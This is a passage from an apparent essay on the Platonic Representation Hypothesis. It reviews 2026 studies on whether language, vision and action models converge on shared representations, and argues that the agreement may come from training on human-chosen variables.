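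Some of the similarity may also come from how engineers build the models. Using a different measure, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models with random settings, and 0.612 between trained ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a related 2026 criticism by Gröger and colleagues, who suggest that accidental correlations are more likely in larger networks and can look like agreement. It calls for tests of how a system uses its representations when it performs a task.

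*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) partly addresses this by intervening on models. For each word, the researchers found the direction inside a network that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation matched most of these directions between language and vision models. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a second model's representation of one region of an image, the second model named a different object in that region. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but the only action it tests is choosing a word.

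*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examined models that predict what will happen in five simulated control tasks. Models with different vision systems became more alike as they learned to predict, but their architecture limited how similar they became. The study did not vary which actions the models could take.

A more basic reason not to read too much into similarities between models is that most of them learned from human text and images, for which people had already chosen the variables. Captions name whole objects, photographers photograph what interests people, and robots learn from demonstrations of human chores. A language model that has read thousands of articles about "total cholesterol" will have that variable even if it would never have needed to invent it. Two models trained on such data could agree because each has copied us, and an AI that later learned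 mainly from its own actions might come to use different variables from ours.

An agent that learns to act from scratch can still inherit the variables we use. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026), Milano and Nolfi trained a simulated agent to follow written instructions using six actions, such as turning left and picking something up. The agent's representations of the instructions came only from learning to act, yet they had a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.73 with those of several language models, nearly as high as the scores between language models.

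But the 108 instructions were all combinations of six phrases such as "pick up", six colours and three kinds of object. To obey them, the agent had to distinguish red from blue and balls from boxes, and language models make the same distinctions. Given other instructions, an agent with the same six actions might have grouped things quite differently.
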